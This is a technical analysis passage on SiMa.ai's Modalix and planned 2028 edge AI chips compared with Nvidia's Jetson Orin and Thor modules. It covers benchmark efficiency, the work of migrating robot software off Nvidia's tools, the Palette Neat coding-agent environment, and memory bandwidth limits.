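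### From the rated peak to real work

At launch, SiMa.ai said that chip offered 50 TOPS at 5 watts, but the kit drew 12.7 watts from the wall. Both figures can be right, because the 5 watts covers the accelerator, while the wall reading includes the Arm cores, memory, Ethernet connection and power supply losses. The wall reading is also within the 10 to 15 watts that SiMa.ai gives for a complete board.

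The chip's speed falls much further short of its rating. ResNet-50 needs roughly 8.2 billion operations per image, so at one image every 1.2 milliseconds the chip performs about 6.8 trillion operations per second, or 14 percent of the rated 50 trillion. When it processes eight images in 3.7 milliseconds, it reaches 17.7 trillion, or 35 percent.

Taken literally, "50 TOPS in 5 watts" means 10 trillion operations per joule, or 0.82 millijoules per image. The measured energy was almost 19 times that, because the system drew 2.5 times the advertised power and ran at about a seventh of the advertised peak.

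Processing images in batches of eight helps because the chip can load each weight once and use it for all eight, and the larger job keeps more of its arithmetic units busy. A drone with eight cameras could fill a batch with one frame from each. A robot with one camera running at 30 frames per second would have to wait almost a quarter of a second to collect eight frames, which is too long if something is in its path.

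Other companies' chips also run far below their peaks. Baltieri and Peruzzi measured several of them on ResNet-50 for *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026), but couldn't connect their test software to SiMa.ai's first chip. The table converts the speeds they measured, SiMa.ai's MLPerf results and Mobileye's figure for Orin into shares of each chip's peak, again using 8.2 billion operations per image.

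| Chip | Rated peak (TOPS) | Images per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiMa.ai first generation, one image at a time | 50 | 833 | 14% |
| SiMa.ai first generation, eight at a time | 50 | 2,162 | 35% |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, no power limit | 138 (dense) | 1,563 | 9% |
| Hailo-8 | 26 | 771 | 24% |
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 12 | 238 | 16% |
| Qualcomm QCS8550 | 48 | 690 | 12% |
| EdgeCortix Sakura II | 60 | 507 | 7% |

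SiMa.ai's 14 percent compares reasonably well with the other chips' figures. Hailo's 24 percent makes its chip look slightly better than it is, because the Hailo-8 takes 5 milliseconds to process an image and reaches 771 images per second only by working on several at once. The Sakura II has a higher rated peak than SiMa.ai's chip but processed ResNet-50 images more slowly. Comparing rated TOPS per watt is therefore a poor way to choose a chip.

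### The missing test of Modalix

SiMa.ai began sending out samples of Modalix in January 2025 but doesn't appear to have entered it in MLPerf. The benchmark is still running, and MLCommons released the results of version 6.1 on 16 September 2026, according to Mathews (2026), in *Posts by Neha Mathews*. *Modalix MLSoC Product Brief v1.3* (2026) promises "best-in-class performance per watt" but gives no measured speed to support the claim.

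SiMa.ai may have good reasons for staying out, such as a shortage of engineers or a lack of customer interest, though Hegde wrote that a couple of its engineers handled the 2023 entry. By 2024 MLPerf's edge category had moved beyond image recognition to the kind of generative model that SiMa.ai built Modalix to run. Nvidia's *Jetson Benchmarks* lists an AGX Orin taking 10.2 seconds to summarize a text with a 6-billion-parameter model in MLPerf 4.0, which would have been easy to compare with a Modalix result on the same test.

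SiMa.ai's own comparison, *SiMa Modalix* (Olsen, 2025), says Modalix runs YOLOv8n, a small model that finds objects in images, at 1,414 frames per second, more than five times as fast as an Orin NX. The frame rate is plausible, since YOLOv8n needs about 8.7 billion operations per image at its standard size, and 1,414 frames per second would therefore take about a quarter of Modalix's rated peak.

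The fivefold lead is less certain because Olsen combined benchmark data from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8, with SiMa.ai's internal testing, and the two may not have used the same method. SiMa.ai's first chip processed 2.6 times as many ResNet-50 images per second in batches of eight as it did one at a time. If Modalix had several frames in progress and the Orin only one, a similar effect could account for half the gap.

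If the fivefold lead is real, the tenfold claim could hold for this model. Modalix's advantage in performance per watt would be 12.5-fold if the Orin NX drew its maximum of 25 watts and Modalix drew 10, but fivefold if both drew 10 watts. The actual figure could be lower than either, and finding it requires measuring both boards on the same job.

For language models, a tenfold lead over the Orin NX in performance per watt is hard to believe. The two have the same memory bandwidth, which sets the same limit on how fast they can generate text. At equal speed, Modalix would have to run on a tenth of the Orin's power, or at most 2.5 watts for the whole module, including memory. It could draw more than that and still have a tenfold lead only if the Orin NX used its memory bandwidth much less efficiently, and Modalix reaches only a third to a half of the limit in SiMa.ai's published results. So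 "consistently more than 10X" is very unlikely to be true across the range of models that SiMa.ai sells Modalix for.

### SiMa.ai's best reply

SiMa.ai could fairly argue that the 2023 results understate its current chip, Modalix. The chip tested then beat Orin despite using an older manufacturing process, and Modalix has since moved from 16 to 6 nanometers. But this probably isn't enough for a tenfold advantage. If the newer process and a better design together cut the whole board's energy per image by two-thirds, the single-stream advantage over Orin would rise from a factor of 1.45 to about 4.4, and the multi-stream advantage from 1.85 to about 5.6. That assumption is generous, because the memory and power supply gain little from a smaller process.

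In *The Silicon Behind Physical AI*, SiMa.ai also argues that Modalix handles every stage of the job, from capturing sensor data to speaking a reply, while competitors need additional chips for some stages. Daws (2026) reports in *Sima.ai Palette 3.0 runs physical AI workloads on a chip* that the company's Palette 3.0 software runs several models at once on one chip. MLPerf doesn't measure any of this, so a robot maker could see a larger saving than the benchmark suggests.

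The argument is weaker against Orin, which also handles most of these other stages on one module. The rest of the pipeline would have to use far more energy on Orin than on Modalix for the figure to rise from 4.4 to 10, and SiMa.ai hasn't published a measurement of that.

Nvidia has announced a Jetson Orin Nano 2 for the first half of 2027 and says it will use 40 percent less power than the Orin Nano Super at the same performance, according to R&D World. If Modalix were ten times as efficient as the Orin Nano Super, it would be about six times as efficient as the Orin Nano 2.

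### A test that would settle it

The hardware makes a fair comparison relatively easy. Modalix comes on a module with the same 260-pin connector as the Orin NX, according to *MLSoC Modalix SOM Product Brief* (2025), and SiMa.ai advertises it as pin-compatible with Jetson Orin. An engineer could test both modules on the same carrier board, with the same camera and the same power meter at the wall. Measuring both at the wall avoids the common mistake of comparing energy figures that cover different hardware. Bazzi and colleagues, for example, compared the estimated energy of their own accelerator and its memory with measurements of Jetson modules that also included the processor cores, a mismatch they acknowledge.

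A fair comparison runs the same model on both modules and checks its accuracy on the same labeled images after converting it for each chip. Careless conversion can make a model much faster but too inaccurate to use. On an Nvidia workstation card, Baltieri and Peruzzi made the image model EfficientNet-B0 run 45 percent faster by converting it from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers with one of Nvidia's tools, but its accuracy fell from 95 to 84 percent. That speedup is as large as SiMa.ai's single-stream lead in MLPerf.

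The test needs a deadline, such as answering within 33 milliseconds of each frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera. Each company should choose the power mode that meets the deadline with the least energy. This would prevent SiMa.ai from comparing itself with a badly configured Orin, and Nvidia from winning on speed that the robot can't use.

Tests should also measure power between frames. At 1.2 milliseconds per image, SiMa.ai's first chip would spend only 36 milliseconds of every second running a model like ResNet-50 on 30 frames, and would be idle for the rest. MLPerf keeps the device busy throughout, so its results don't show how much power a board draws when idle. For a robot with one camera and a small model, that idle power could affect battery life more than the energy used to process each image.

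## What it takes to move from Nvidia's software

Besides buying new hardware, a robot maker that leaves Nvidia may have to change its circuit board, find drivers for its cameras and other sensors, convert its AI models, rewrite its CUDA code, recheck accuracy, renew safety certificates and retrain staff. SiMa.ai says its pin-compatible module and its Palette Neat software remove most of this work. The module fits boards made for Nvidia's smaller Orin modules, and common vision models are probably easy to convert. But SiMa.ai hasn't named a customer that has completed the whole move, or published how long one took.

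Most of these costs are the same whether a company makes a hundred robots or a hundred thousand. Suppose the move takes three engineers four months, each engineer costs $15,000 a month, and Modalix saves $100 per robot. The company spends $180,000 and has to sell 1,800 robots to recover it. If the same engineers finish in two weeks, the company spends $22,500 and has to sell only 225. Faster migration would therefore matter most for winning smaller customers.

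### CUDA, TensorRT and JetPack

CUDA lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics processors for general calculations. Most AI developers build models in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's ready-made CUDA routines, so they never write CUDA code themselves. The trained model is a list of operations and weights with no CUDA code in it, as Roldan and Davila (2025) explain in *Breaking Free from the CUDA Lock-in*, a post for SiMa.ai.

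TensorRT turns a trained model into a program for a particular Nvidia chip. It merges layers, picks a fast routine for each operation and can convert the model's numbers to 8-bit integers (INT8). The resulting file runs only on Nvidia hardware.

Jetson modules run on JetPack software. It includes Linux, drivers, CUDA, TensorRT and video tools, according to Applied EE's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*. One of those tools, DeepStream, links the steps between a camera and a model's output into a pipeline.

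Roldan and Davila tell potential customers, "You never wrote CUDA in the first place," which is fair for a team that trains a standard model and runs it. But a robot's program also relies on Nvidia's JetPack to read cameras, decode video and resize frames, and the Nvidia-specific parts of the program won't run on SiMa.ai's chip.

Staying with Nvidia also takes work. Engineers often have to rebuild their TensorRT files after upgrading JetPack or changing Jetson models. Connect Tech's *Jetson Migration Guide* (2026) advises customers moving to Thor to plan for "a full software stack transition". Those customers can still reuse much of their CUDA code and their engineers' knowledge of Nvidia's tools.

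### Swapping the module

A company whose warehouse robot runs four cameras on an Orin module would first unplug that module and plug in a Modalix.

Rangasayee (2026), in *Dismantling the GPU Moat to Scale Physical AI*, calls Modalix "pin-for-pin compatible with NVIDIA's Orin SoM" without saying which Orin module he means. *ARK Just A Jetson with Modalix MLSoC Bundle*, from ARK Electronics, which makes circuit boards for drones, limits the compatibility to the Orin NX and Orin Nano. The Modalix module is the same size as those two, 69.6 by 45 millimeters, according to *Modalix SoM Product Brief* (2026) and Macnica's *NVIDIA® Jetson Orin NX and Orin Nano*. The AGX Orin is larger and has a different connector, so a company that uses one would need a new board to switch.

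ARK Electronics also lists a faster, 40-watt "Super" mode for the Orin NX 16GB. A fifth of that is 8 watts, so Rangasayee's claim that Modalix needs a fifth of Orin's power could refer to this mode.

ARK sells Modalix on the same carrier boards it makes for Jetson modules, from $1,777 with a board, heatsink and fan. That is good evidence that some customers can avoid a redesign. But not every connection works after the swap. ARK Electronics' *ARK Jetson PAB V3 Modalix Bundle* lists these differences on a drone board:

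- The serial link between the module and the flight controller doesn't work, so the two have to communicate over USB or Ethernet.
- Ethernet runs at 100 megabits per second instead of a gigabit, and doesn't work at all until the customer installs ARK's configuration files.
- The module has no CAN port, a type of connection common in vehicles and robots.
- The slot for a Wi-Fi card lacks the data connection that the card needs.

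Some of these problems depend on the board. On the general-purpose board in ARK Electronics' *ARK Just A Jetson Modalix Bundle*, gigabit Ethernet works immediately, but the missing CAN port affects both boards. If the warehouse robot controls its motors through the Orin's CAN port, the company will have to add an adapter or change the board after all. A "pin-compatible" module fits the socket, but a customer still has to check every connection the robot uses.

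### Drivers and cameras

The company then has to replace the operating system. Modalix runs eLxr, a Debian-based version of Linux, and ARK tells customers not to use Nvidia's installer. For a customer's own carrier board, SiMa.ai's *Hardware Documentation* calls for "device-tree changes", meaning changes to the file Linux uses to identify which components are on which connections.

Cameras need matching files too. SiMa.ai's *MIPI Camera Interfaces* lists files for five camera sensors, each from one manufacturer, on boards from three companies. A robot maker that uses another camera may have to write a driver or device-tree file, or persuade SiMa.ai or the camera's manufacturer to write one.

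Even a supported camera may produce slightly different pictures on Modalix than on Orin, because the two have different image signal processors. A change in color or noise could make a model less accurate if its training images all came from the old system. SiMa.ai has a guide to tuning the processor for a particular camera, but *Reference Documents* shows that customers have to ask for it.

### Converting the model

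The model is the most portable part of the robot's software. The company exports it to ONNX, an open file format that stores a model's operations and weights. SiMa.ai's compiler reads the file and flags operations it can't handle.

The next step is quantization, usually to INT8. During calibration, the software runs sample images through the model, records the range of values in each layer and uses those ranges to choose the rounding steps. The samples should resemble what the robot will see. If they all come from a bright warehouse, the ranges may not suit a dark one. The compiler then packages the model into an archive that Modalix can run.

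Roldan and Davila say about 95 percent of models migrate "with zero friction". They don't say how many models SiMa.ai tried or which ones. For the remaining 5 percent, they suggest replacing an unsupported operation with standard ones or writing a custom extension. Some replacements give exactly the same result, while others change the model enough to require retraining.

The best outside evidence on this problem comes from Covision Lab in Italy, where Baltieri and Peruzzi tried to run twelve image models on several chips, with an Nvidia workstation card for comparison.

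| Hardware | Models that failed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX A5000 | 0 |
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 0 |
| Qualcomm IQ-9075 | 0 |
| Qualcomm QCS8550 | 1 |
| Hailo-8 | 4 |
| EdgeCortix Sakura II | 4 |
| Axelera Metis | 6 |
| SiMa.ai first generation | not tested |

The Hailo, EdgeCortix and Axelera chips all failed on ConvNeXt-Tiny, EfficientNet-B0 and Tiny-ViT. Baltieri and Peruzzi blame the chips' limited support for transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. That can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional models, and the Hailo-8 did run a different vision transformer. They also say that reworking a failed model's operations to suit the chip can make it work and run fast.

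SiMa.ai's chip might do better than these three. Its software can divide a model among the accelerator, the vision processor and the Arm cores, according to *Palette Product Brief* (2026). An operation the accelerator doesn't support may therefore still run on one of the others, though probably more slowly.

A model that compiles can still lose accuracy, as EfficientNet-B0 did on Covision Lab's Nvidia card. MobileNetV3-Small lost much more, falling from 86 percent accuracy to 72 percent with one INT8 method and to 33 percent with another. A company already using Orin has presumably dealt with this problem, but it has to check accuracy again on Modalix because the new compiler may round numbers differently. SiMa.ai lets developers keep sensitive parts of a model in BF16, which should help.

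### Why Covision Lab couldn't test SiMa.ai's chip

Covision Lab's test program sends each chip an array of numbers, called a tensor, and reads one back. When Baltieri and Peruzzi tried SiMa.ai's first-generation chip, its software offered only a complete pipeline built with GStreamer, an open-source system for processing video. They couldn't send it a tensor directly, so they left the chip out of the results.

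Palette Neat removes this limit for Modalix. SiMa.ai's documentation page *Model* shows a program passing in a tensor and getting the output in one call. It also describes a built-in benchmark that reports speed and, if the board's power monitor is working, energy use. GStreamer still runs underneath, according to *Palette Neat Official Release* (2026), but testers no longer have to build a pipeline with it.

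SiMa.ai released Neat for Modalix, so it may not help with the older chip. But Covision Lab could now run its twelve models on a Modalix board, and if the 95 percent figure holds for models like these, at most one should fail.

### Rebuilding the pipeline

A working model is only part of the warehouse robot's software. If the company used DeepStream to decode video and track people, it has to rebuild those steps with SiMa.ai's tools. It also has to replace any CUDA code its engineers wrote, such as a routine that combines the four cameras' images into one view.

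Roldan and Davila suggest moving CUDA code that prepares images or processes results to Modalix's eight Arm cores. Four high-definition cameras at 30 frames per second produce about 249 million pixels per second. The cores run at 1.4 GHz, so together they have about 45 clock cycles per pixel if they do nothing else. That is enough for simple arithmetic but may be too little for a complicated routine. Some of the code could move to the chip's vision processor instead, but an engineer would have to rewrite it first.

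The company should then measure the delay from camera to motor command, since a fast model doesn't help if frames spend too long waiting to be resized. It also has to repeat its accuracy tests with real cameras in a real warehouse.

Safety certification may take longer than any of the programming. If the cameras help stop the robot before it hits someone, replacing the computer will often require a new safety assessment. If a separate, certified laser scanner does that job, the change may have little effect on certification. Roldan and Davila's migration checklist includes accuracy, speed and fleet testing but not certification.

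### What Palette Neat does

SiMa.ai launched Palette Neat on 16 June 2026 to automate much of this work. It has two main parts, an execution library and an agent layer, according to *SiMa.ai Launches Palette Neat, Industry's First Agentic Environment for Physical AI* (2026).

The library gives developers a simpler way to program Modalix in Python or C++. A developer loads a compiled model, connects it to inputs, outputs and other processing steps in what SiMa.ai calls a graph, and runs the graph on the chip. The library handles much of the data movement among the chip's processors.

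The agent layer helps coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, use this library. *Scaling Physical AI. Pushbutton experience*, a SiMa.ai product page, names Codex and Claude as the agents. SiMa.ai therefore doesn't need its own coding model. It supplies the tools and a set of written instructions it calls playbooks.

Suppose a developer asks for a program that finds people in a camera feed and draws boxes around them. The agent can compile a detection model, write code that loads it, set the minimum confidence for drawing a box and connect the camera to the model. It can then run the program on a development kit and use the error messages to fix mistakes. It produces ordinary source code that an engineer can read and change.

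Rangasayee imagines a much harder request, in which a developer asks Neat to combine 16 cameras, two laser scanners and a radar within a set delay and power limit. He doesn't show the resulting program. The Modalix module has four two-lane camera connections, so 16 cameras would need extra hardware to combine their signals or would have to send video over a network. Its video decoder can handle one 4K stream at 60 frames per second, the same number of pixels as eight high-definition streams at 30. An agent would have to work within these hardware limits, which it could do by lowering the resolution or frame rate.

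SiMa.ai has put the library, development environment, model compiler, example applications and playbooks on GitHub. The software is still young. Its first public versions were 0.1.0 and 0.2.0, and the installation instructions for *sima-vision*, a package of ready-made camera applications on PyPI, require 0.3.0. The instructions also include logging in to SiMa.ai's portal before installing the core library, even though Neat is open source.

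The documentation has mistakes that could mislead an agent as easily as a person. The worked example in *MIPI Camera Interfaces* uses a file that isn't in the full list on the same page. The sample pipeline in *Palette Product Brief* ends with a second input where it should have an output.

SiMa.ai has promised an easy alternative to Nvidia before. VentureBeat reported that Rangasayee expected Edgematic, the company's earlier no-code tool, to win customers through ease of use and performance. Roldan and Davila still recommended Edgematic in October 2025, but it doesn't appear in the July 2026 edition of *Palette Product Brief*. Customers who built their pipelines with it may now have to learn another SiMa.ai tool.

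### The claims about code and time

SiMa.ai says developers can keep about 90 percent of their existing code. The launch announcement doesn't specify whether this is measured in lines, files or hours of work, or whose software the company examined. SiliconANGLE's *SiMa.ai cuts physical AI deployment from months to days* (2026) repeats the figure without testing it.

The number is believable, but it is a poor measure of the effort involved. The warehouse robot might have 100,000 lines of code, of which 10,000 use Nvidia's tools and the rest plan routes, control motors and communicate with the warehouse's computers. Orin and Modalix both have Arm processors and run Linux, so most of that other code should work after recompiling, with or without Palette Neat. The company would keep 90 percent of its code but still have to replace the 10,000 lines that depend on Nvidia.

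SiMa.ai claims that Neat cuts development from "months to days" without publishing a baseline or identifying a project that sped up this much. It advertises "Seamless migration in a single prompt" on its product page, but its guide, *Reduce Your Reliance on NVIDIA Jetson*, has five steps for moving a model, four for moving an application and a 14-point checklist.

The claim that a customer can move CUDA code to SiMa.ai's software in a day is easy to meet if the customer never wrote any CUDA. A coding agent could also plausibly rewrite a few short routines in a day. Testing them on a moving robot would take longer, and SiMa.ai hasn't published an example showing which parts of the job the one-day claim covers.

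ARK is the closest to an outside example. It has adapted its carrier boards and their software, ARK-OS, to Modalix. Its documentation explains what works and what doesn't, which makes it more useful than a customer testimonial. But ARK sells the bundles, and it doesn't say how long the work took or whether it used Palette Neat. ARK-OS also isn't a robot's full AI application, so the example supports the claim about the board much better than the claims about code and time.

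### Coding agents and Nvidia's hold

Nvidia brought similar tools to Jetson about two weeks before SiMa.ai launched what it called the industry's first agentic environment for physical AI. In announcing JetPack 7.2, Nvidia said its new "agent skills" cut a task from weeks to days, a claim about as vague as SiMa.ai's.

An agent skill is a set of instructions telling a coding agent which tools to call and how to check the result. Nvidia's *Jetson Agent Skills* offers them for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so SiMa.ai and Nvidia are writing instructions for some of the same agents. With Nvidia's skills, an agent can customize Linux, reduce memory use and test models. Other skills, in Nvidia's *DS AI Agent*, help build and repair DeepStream pipelines.

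Nvidia's announcement also names companies that use Jetson, though it doesn't attribute their results to the new skills. SandStar, which makes AI vending machines, says it cut memory use by nearly 40 percent and moved from 16 GB devices to 8 GB ones. At 2026 memory prices, a saving like that could remove much of the financial reason to switch chips.

Coding agents should still weaken Nvidia's hold on its customers. SiliconANGLE notes that developers tend to choose tools they already know, and an agent that can read SiMa.ai's documentation reduces how much they have to learn. An agent also makes a trial cheaper, since a robot maker could buy one Modalix board, have the agent port the main camera pipeline and measure the result before committing.

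SiMa.ai has more to gain from this than Nvidia because it has far fewer customers to lose. Nvidia may keep some advantage, since agents were probably trained on much more public code for CUDA than for Modalix. Good playbooks can make up for part of that difference.

But easy porting would also make Palette Neat less distinctive. Hailo and Qualcomm can write playbooks for the same agents, and a robot maker that moved to Modalix in a week could leave just as quickly. SiMa.ai would then have to keep customers through price, power use and reliable supply.

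## The planned 2028 chip compared with Nvidia's and other rivals' chips

SiMa.ai plans to release hardware with a peak of 1,000 dense TOPS in the first half of 2028. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, the chip would have almost twice the peak of Jetson Thor, Nvidia's fastest robot module. According to one report, it would need less than half of Thor's maximum power. But Axelera, another chip startup, already advertises nearly the same efficiency, and Nvidia may have a successor to Thor by the time SiMa.ai's chip is on sale.

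### The target and where it comes from

The 1,000 dense TOPS figure is the best-supported part of the plan, because Evertiq takes it from SiMa.ai's press release. Evertiq gives no power figure and no comparison with Thor. Those come from secondary reports, which disagree about how the chip's power use compares with Thor's. Hart gives 60 watts and reports a claim of twice Thor's performance "at the same power envelope". Koetsier says the chip would double Thor's performance "at a fraction of the wattage". SiMa.ai doesn't appear to have published either version, so the 60 watts is best treated as a reported goal.

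Both versions could come from the same numbers. Owners can set a Thor module's power limit anywhere from 40 to 130 watts, so 60 watts is within Thor's range and also less than half its maximum.

The planned chip would deliver 16.7 TOPS per watt if it reached 1,000 TOPS at 60 watts. Modalix peaks at 50 TOPS, and SiMa.ai advertises it at under 10 watts, or roughly 5 TOPS per watt, so the company has to more than triple its efficiency while making the chip 20 times as fast. A newer manufacturing process would help, but SiMa.ai hasn't named one. It also hasn't said whether the 60 watts covers the accelerator, the whole chip or a module with its memory.

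### Thor's peak on the same scale

Dotson compares SiMa.ai's 1,000 TOPS with 2,000 for Thor, which makes the new chip look half as fast. The two figures count different things. Nvidia's number is a sparse peak in FP4, a 4-bit format. Nvidia's specifications for the Jetson T5000, the top Thor module, allow a fairer comparison in two steps:

- The advertised peak is 2,070 trillion operations per second in sparse FP4. Counting every operation halves it to 1,035 in dense FP4.
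- Moving from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers halves it again, to about 517 dense TOPS.

Nvidia lists both the 1,035 and 517 figures in the same table. The 517 figure is for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. For INT8, which SiMa.ai has used for its ratings, Nvidia lists only a sparse peak of 1,035, half of which is also about 517.

If SiMa.ai's target is an 8-bit figure, it is 1.9 times Thor's 8-bit peak, so "double Thor" is roughly right. If it is a 4-bit figure, the two chips have almost the same peak and the claim is wrong. The 8-bit reading is more likely because SiMa.ai rated its first chip in INT8 and because only that reading matches the advertised doubling.

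The comparison with Thor depends on its power setting, which is adjustable. Nvidia quotes Thor's peak speed at the full 130 watts, and a module limited to 60 watts would run slower. The table shows SiMa.ai's lead at both settings, assuming Thor's speed falls in proportion to its power.

| Format of SiMa.ai's 1,000 TOPS | Lead over Thor at 130 W | Lead over Thor at 60 W |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |
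| 4-bit | none | 2.1 times |

The assumption seems reasonable for peak figures, judging by Nvidia's smaller T4000 module. The T4000 has a dense 8-bit peak of 300 TOPS at up to 70 watts, or 4.3 TOPS per watt, compared with 4.0 for the T5000 at 130 watts. A robot maker with about 60 watts available would probably buy the T4000 rather than the T5000, and SiMa.ai's target is 3.3 times the T4000's peak. So if the new chip meets its target in 8-bit arithmetic, "twice Thor at the same power" would understate its advantage on paper.

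SiMa.ai's first chip suggests that the lead will be smaller in practice. Its accelerator was rated at 10 TOPS per watt, while the Jetson AGX Orin's dense peak works out at 2.3 TOPS per watt at 60 watts. That 4.3-fold lead shrank to 1.45-fold when both companies measured whole systems in MLPerf, partly because the 10 TOPS per watt covered only the accelerator. The new chip's lead over Thor could shrink just as much if its 60 watts also covers only the accelerator, but more of it should remain if the figure covers a complete module.

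Nvidia advertises Thor as 3.5 times as energy-efficient as the AGX Orin. Thor's peak of 2,070 trillion operations per second is 7.5 times the AGX Orin's 275, and its maximum power is 2.2 times as high, which gives almost exactly 3.5. But Thor's peak is for 4-bit operations, while the AGX Orin's is for 8-bit ones. Using dense 8-bit peaks for both, Thor is about 1.7 times as energy-efficient.

### The missing memory figure

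SiMa.ai hasn't announced the new chip's memory bandwidth, which will largely determine how fast it generates text. Nvidia's upcoming T3000 module, for example, has only 42 percent of the T5000's peak compute but the same 273 GB/s bandwidth, and Nvidia says the two perform similarly on language models and vision-language models.

Nvidia's benchmarks of Thor against the AGX Orin, with up to eight requests running at once, are more mixed. Llama 3.1 8B produced 151 tokens per second on Thor and 112 on the AGX Orin. That 1.34-fold gain almost exactly matches the difference in memory bandwidth, although Thor's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic is nearly four times as high. Two models with 32 billion parameters ran 4.7 and 4.9 times as fast on Thor, which is more than the added bandwidth can explain. Thor's circuits for 4-bit arithmetic or better software may account for these larger gains.

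If the planned SiMa.ai chip ran an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights for a single user, it could generate at most 68 tokens per second with Thor's memory bandwidth. With Modalix's 102 GB/s, it could generate only about 25, the same limit as Modalix today, despite having 20 times the TOPS. Doubling Thor's speed would take about 546 GB/s.

That much bandwidth is expensive because SiMa.ai would need faster memory than Thor's or a connection twice as wide, which usually means more memory chips. These chips also use power and may still be scarce in 2028. Modalix has about 2 GB/s of bandwidth per TOPS. Keeping that ratio at 1,000 TOPS would take about 2,000 GB/s, more than seven times Thor's bandwidth, so the new chip will almost certainly have far less bandwidth per TOPS than Modalix.

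The extra TOPS would still help with other work. Processing each frame from a car's many cameras takes a lot of arithmetic, and so does reading a long prompt. GR00T, Nvidia's family of models for humanoid robots, turns camera images and instructions into movements. Nvidia found that two versions of it ran 2.5 and 2.7 times as fast on Thor as on the AGX Orin, a larger gain than for Llama 3.1 8B. SiMa.ai is aiming the new chip at this kind of machine.

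### Where Modalix competes today

The table compares Nvidia's lineup and SiMa.ai's chips on the same scale. Each power figure is either a range of settings or the maximum, except for Modalix, whose "under 10 W" probably describes the chip alone on typical work.

| Product | Dense 8-bit TOPS | Power | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 33 | 7–25 W | 102 GB/s | 8 GB | now |
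| **Modalix** | 50 | under 10 W | 102 GB/s | 8–32 GB | now |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 138 | 15–60 W | 205 GB/s | 64 GB | now |
| Jetson T4000 | 300 | 40–70 W | 273 GB/s | 64 GB | now |
| Jetson T5000 | 517 | 40–130 W | 273 GB/s | 128 GB | now |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 | about 39 | 15–40 W | not found | 8 GB | first half of 2027 |
| Jetson T2000 | about 100 | 40 W | 137 GB/s | 16 GB | early 2027 |
| Jetson T3000 | about 216 | 70 W | 273 GB/s | 32 GB | early 2027 |
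| **SiMa.ai's next chip** | 1,000 (target) | 60 W (reported) | not announced | not announced | first half of 2028 |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from Nvidia's advertised peaks. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics chip market, describes the T3000's advertised 865 as a sparse FP4 peak, so the estimate is a quarter of that, about 216. The T2000 estimate assumes Nvidia counted its 400 the same way. The power figures for these two modules come from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA launches Jetson Thor T3000 and T2000 for humanoid robots*. Jon Peddie Research says Nvidia hasn't published the T3000's full power specifications, though Nvidia says the module needs roughly half as much power as the T5000.

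Modalix competes with the Orin Nano and Orin NX modules and fits the same socket. Connect Tech, which makes boards for Jetson modules, lists the Orin NX 16GB with the same 102 GB/s of bandwidth and power settings from 10 to 40 watts. Modalix suits a drone or smart camera that runs vision models all day and has perhaps 10 watts to spare. If SiMa.ai can supply the 32 GB version, Modalix can also offer more memory than either rival.

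SiMa.ai's current chip, Modalix, doesn't compete with Nvidia's Thor. The Thor T5000 has ten times Modalix's peak compute, 2.7 times its memory bandwidth and four times the memory of the largest Modalix module. A humanoid robot that runs a large model to plan its movements needs hardware of that class, and Nvidia already counts 1X, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics among the companies building on Thor. Until 2028, SiMa.ai can offer them only several Modalix chips working together.

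Prices are harder to compare because Nvidia and SiMa.ai publish different information. Nvidia's Thor developer kit cost $3,499 at its launch in August 2025, but Nvidia's shop page, *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*, now lists it at $5,499. The memory shortage is the most likely reason for the 57 percent increase, since the kit has 128 GB of memory. SiMa.ai's Modalix kit cost $1,499 in August 2025, which makes it cheaper for a machine that needs only 50 TOPS. But that price is about $30 per dense TOPS, compared with about $11 for the Thor kit even at its higher price.

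Software may make Modalix faster before the new chip arrives. *SiMa.ai Palette 3.0 promises up to 3.5x faster on-device LLMs* (Popa, 2026) reported in November that the company's latest update runs language models up to 3.5 times as fast on its chips. The speeds SiMa.ai has posted for four models on Modalix are already a third to a half of what its memory allows, so text generation could become at most two to three times as fast as those speeds. A 3.5-fold gain would need either a slower starting point or a method such as speculative decoding. The figure could also refer to reading prompts, where Modalix has used as little as 13 percent of its peak and has much more room to improve.

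### What Nvidia will sell in 2027 and 2028

Nvidia has announced three new robot modules for 2027, all of them cheaper or smaller designs rather than successors to Thor.

The Orin Nano 2 is the most direct threat to Modalix. Nvidia announced it on 25 August 2026 and promises twice the inference performance of its predecessor. Its rated peak rises only from 67 to 78 TOPS, so StorageReview is wrong to treat 78 TOPS as double the old module's throughput. Magazin Mehatronika, an electronics magazine, attributes the gains partly to memory bandwidth. If Nvidia has raised that bandwidth well above 102 GB/s, the Orin Nano 2 will also have a higher maximum text-generation speed than Modalix.

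Magazin Mehatronika puts the Orin Nano 2's power range at 15 to 40 watts, up from 7 to 25 for the older Orin Nano. This leaves SiMa.ai some room to compete for low-power devices. A device with only 10 watts for computing can't use the new Nvidia module even at its lowest setting, so its maker would have to choose among the older Orin Nano, Modalix and an even smaller chip.

The T2000 will compete for use in larger drones and mobile robots. It should have twice Modalix's peak performance and a third more memory bandwidth, but at 40 watts it would deliver only about half as many rated TOPS per watt. The T3000 is more likely to affect the 2028 chip. By then it will have been on sale for a year or more, and it will run the same software as the T5000. Developers can already prepare for it by emulating its performance on a Thor developer kit. Nvidia presents it as a way to reduce costs while memory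 is expensive, which weakens SiMa.ai's complaint that Thor is too costly for mass-produced machines.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced a successor to Thor for robots, but its plans for other products suggest that one could arrive at about the same time as SiMa.ai's chip. Thor uses Blackwell, a graphics architecture that Nvidia also sells in data centers. Nvidia's data-center chips will move to Rubin Ultra in 2027 and to a further architecture, Feynman, in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech, a hardware news site, expects Rubin to replace Blackwell in Nvidia's laptop chips in 2028, which would show that Nvidia can use it in a battery-powered device. Nvidia's roadmap for its car developer kits lists Xavier in 2018, Orin in 2021 and Thor in 2024, and another three-year gap would put the next one in 2027. The robot version of Thor reached the market the year after the roadmap's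 date for the car version, so a similar delay would put the next robot version in 2028.

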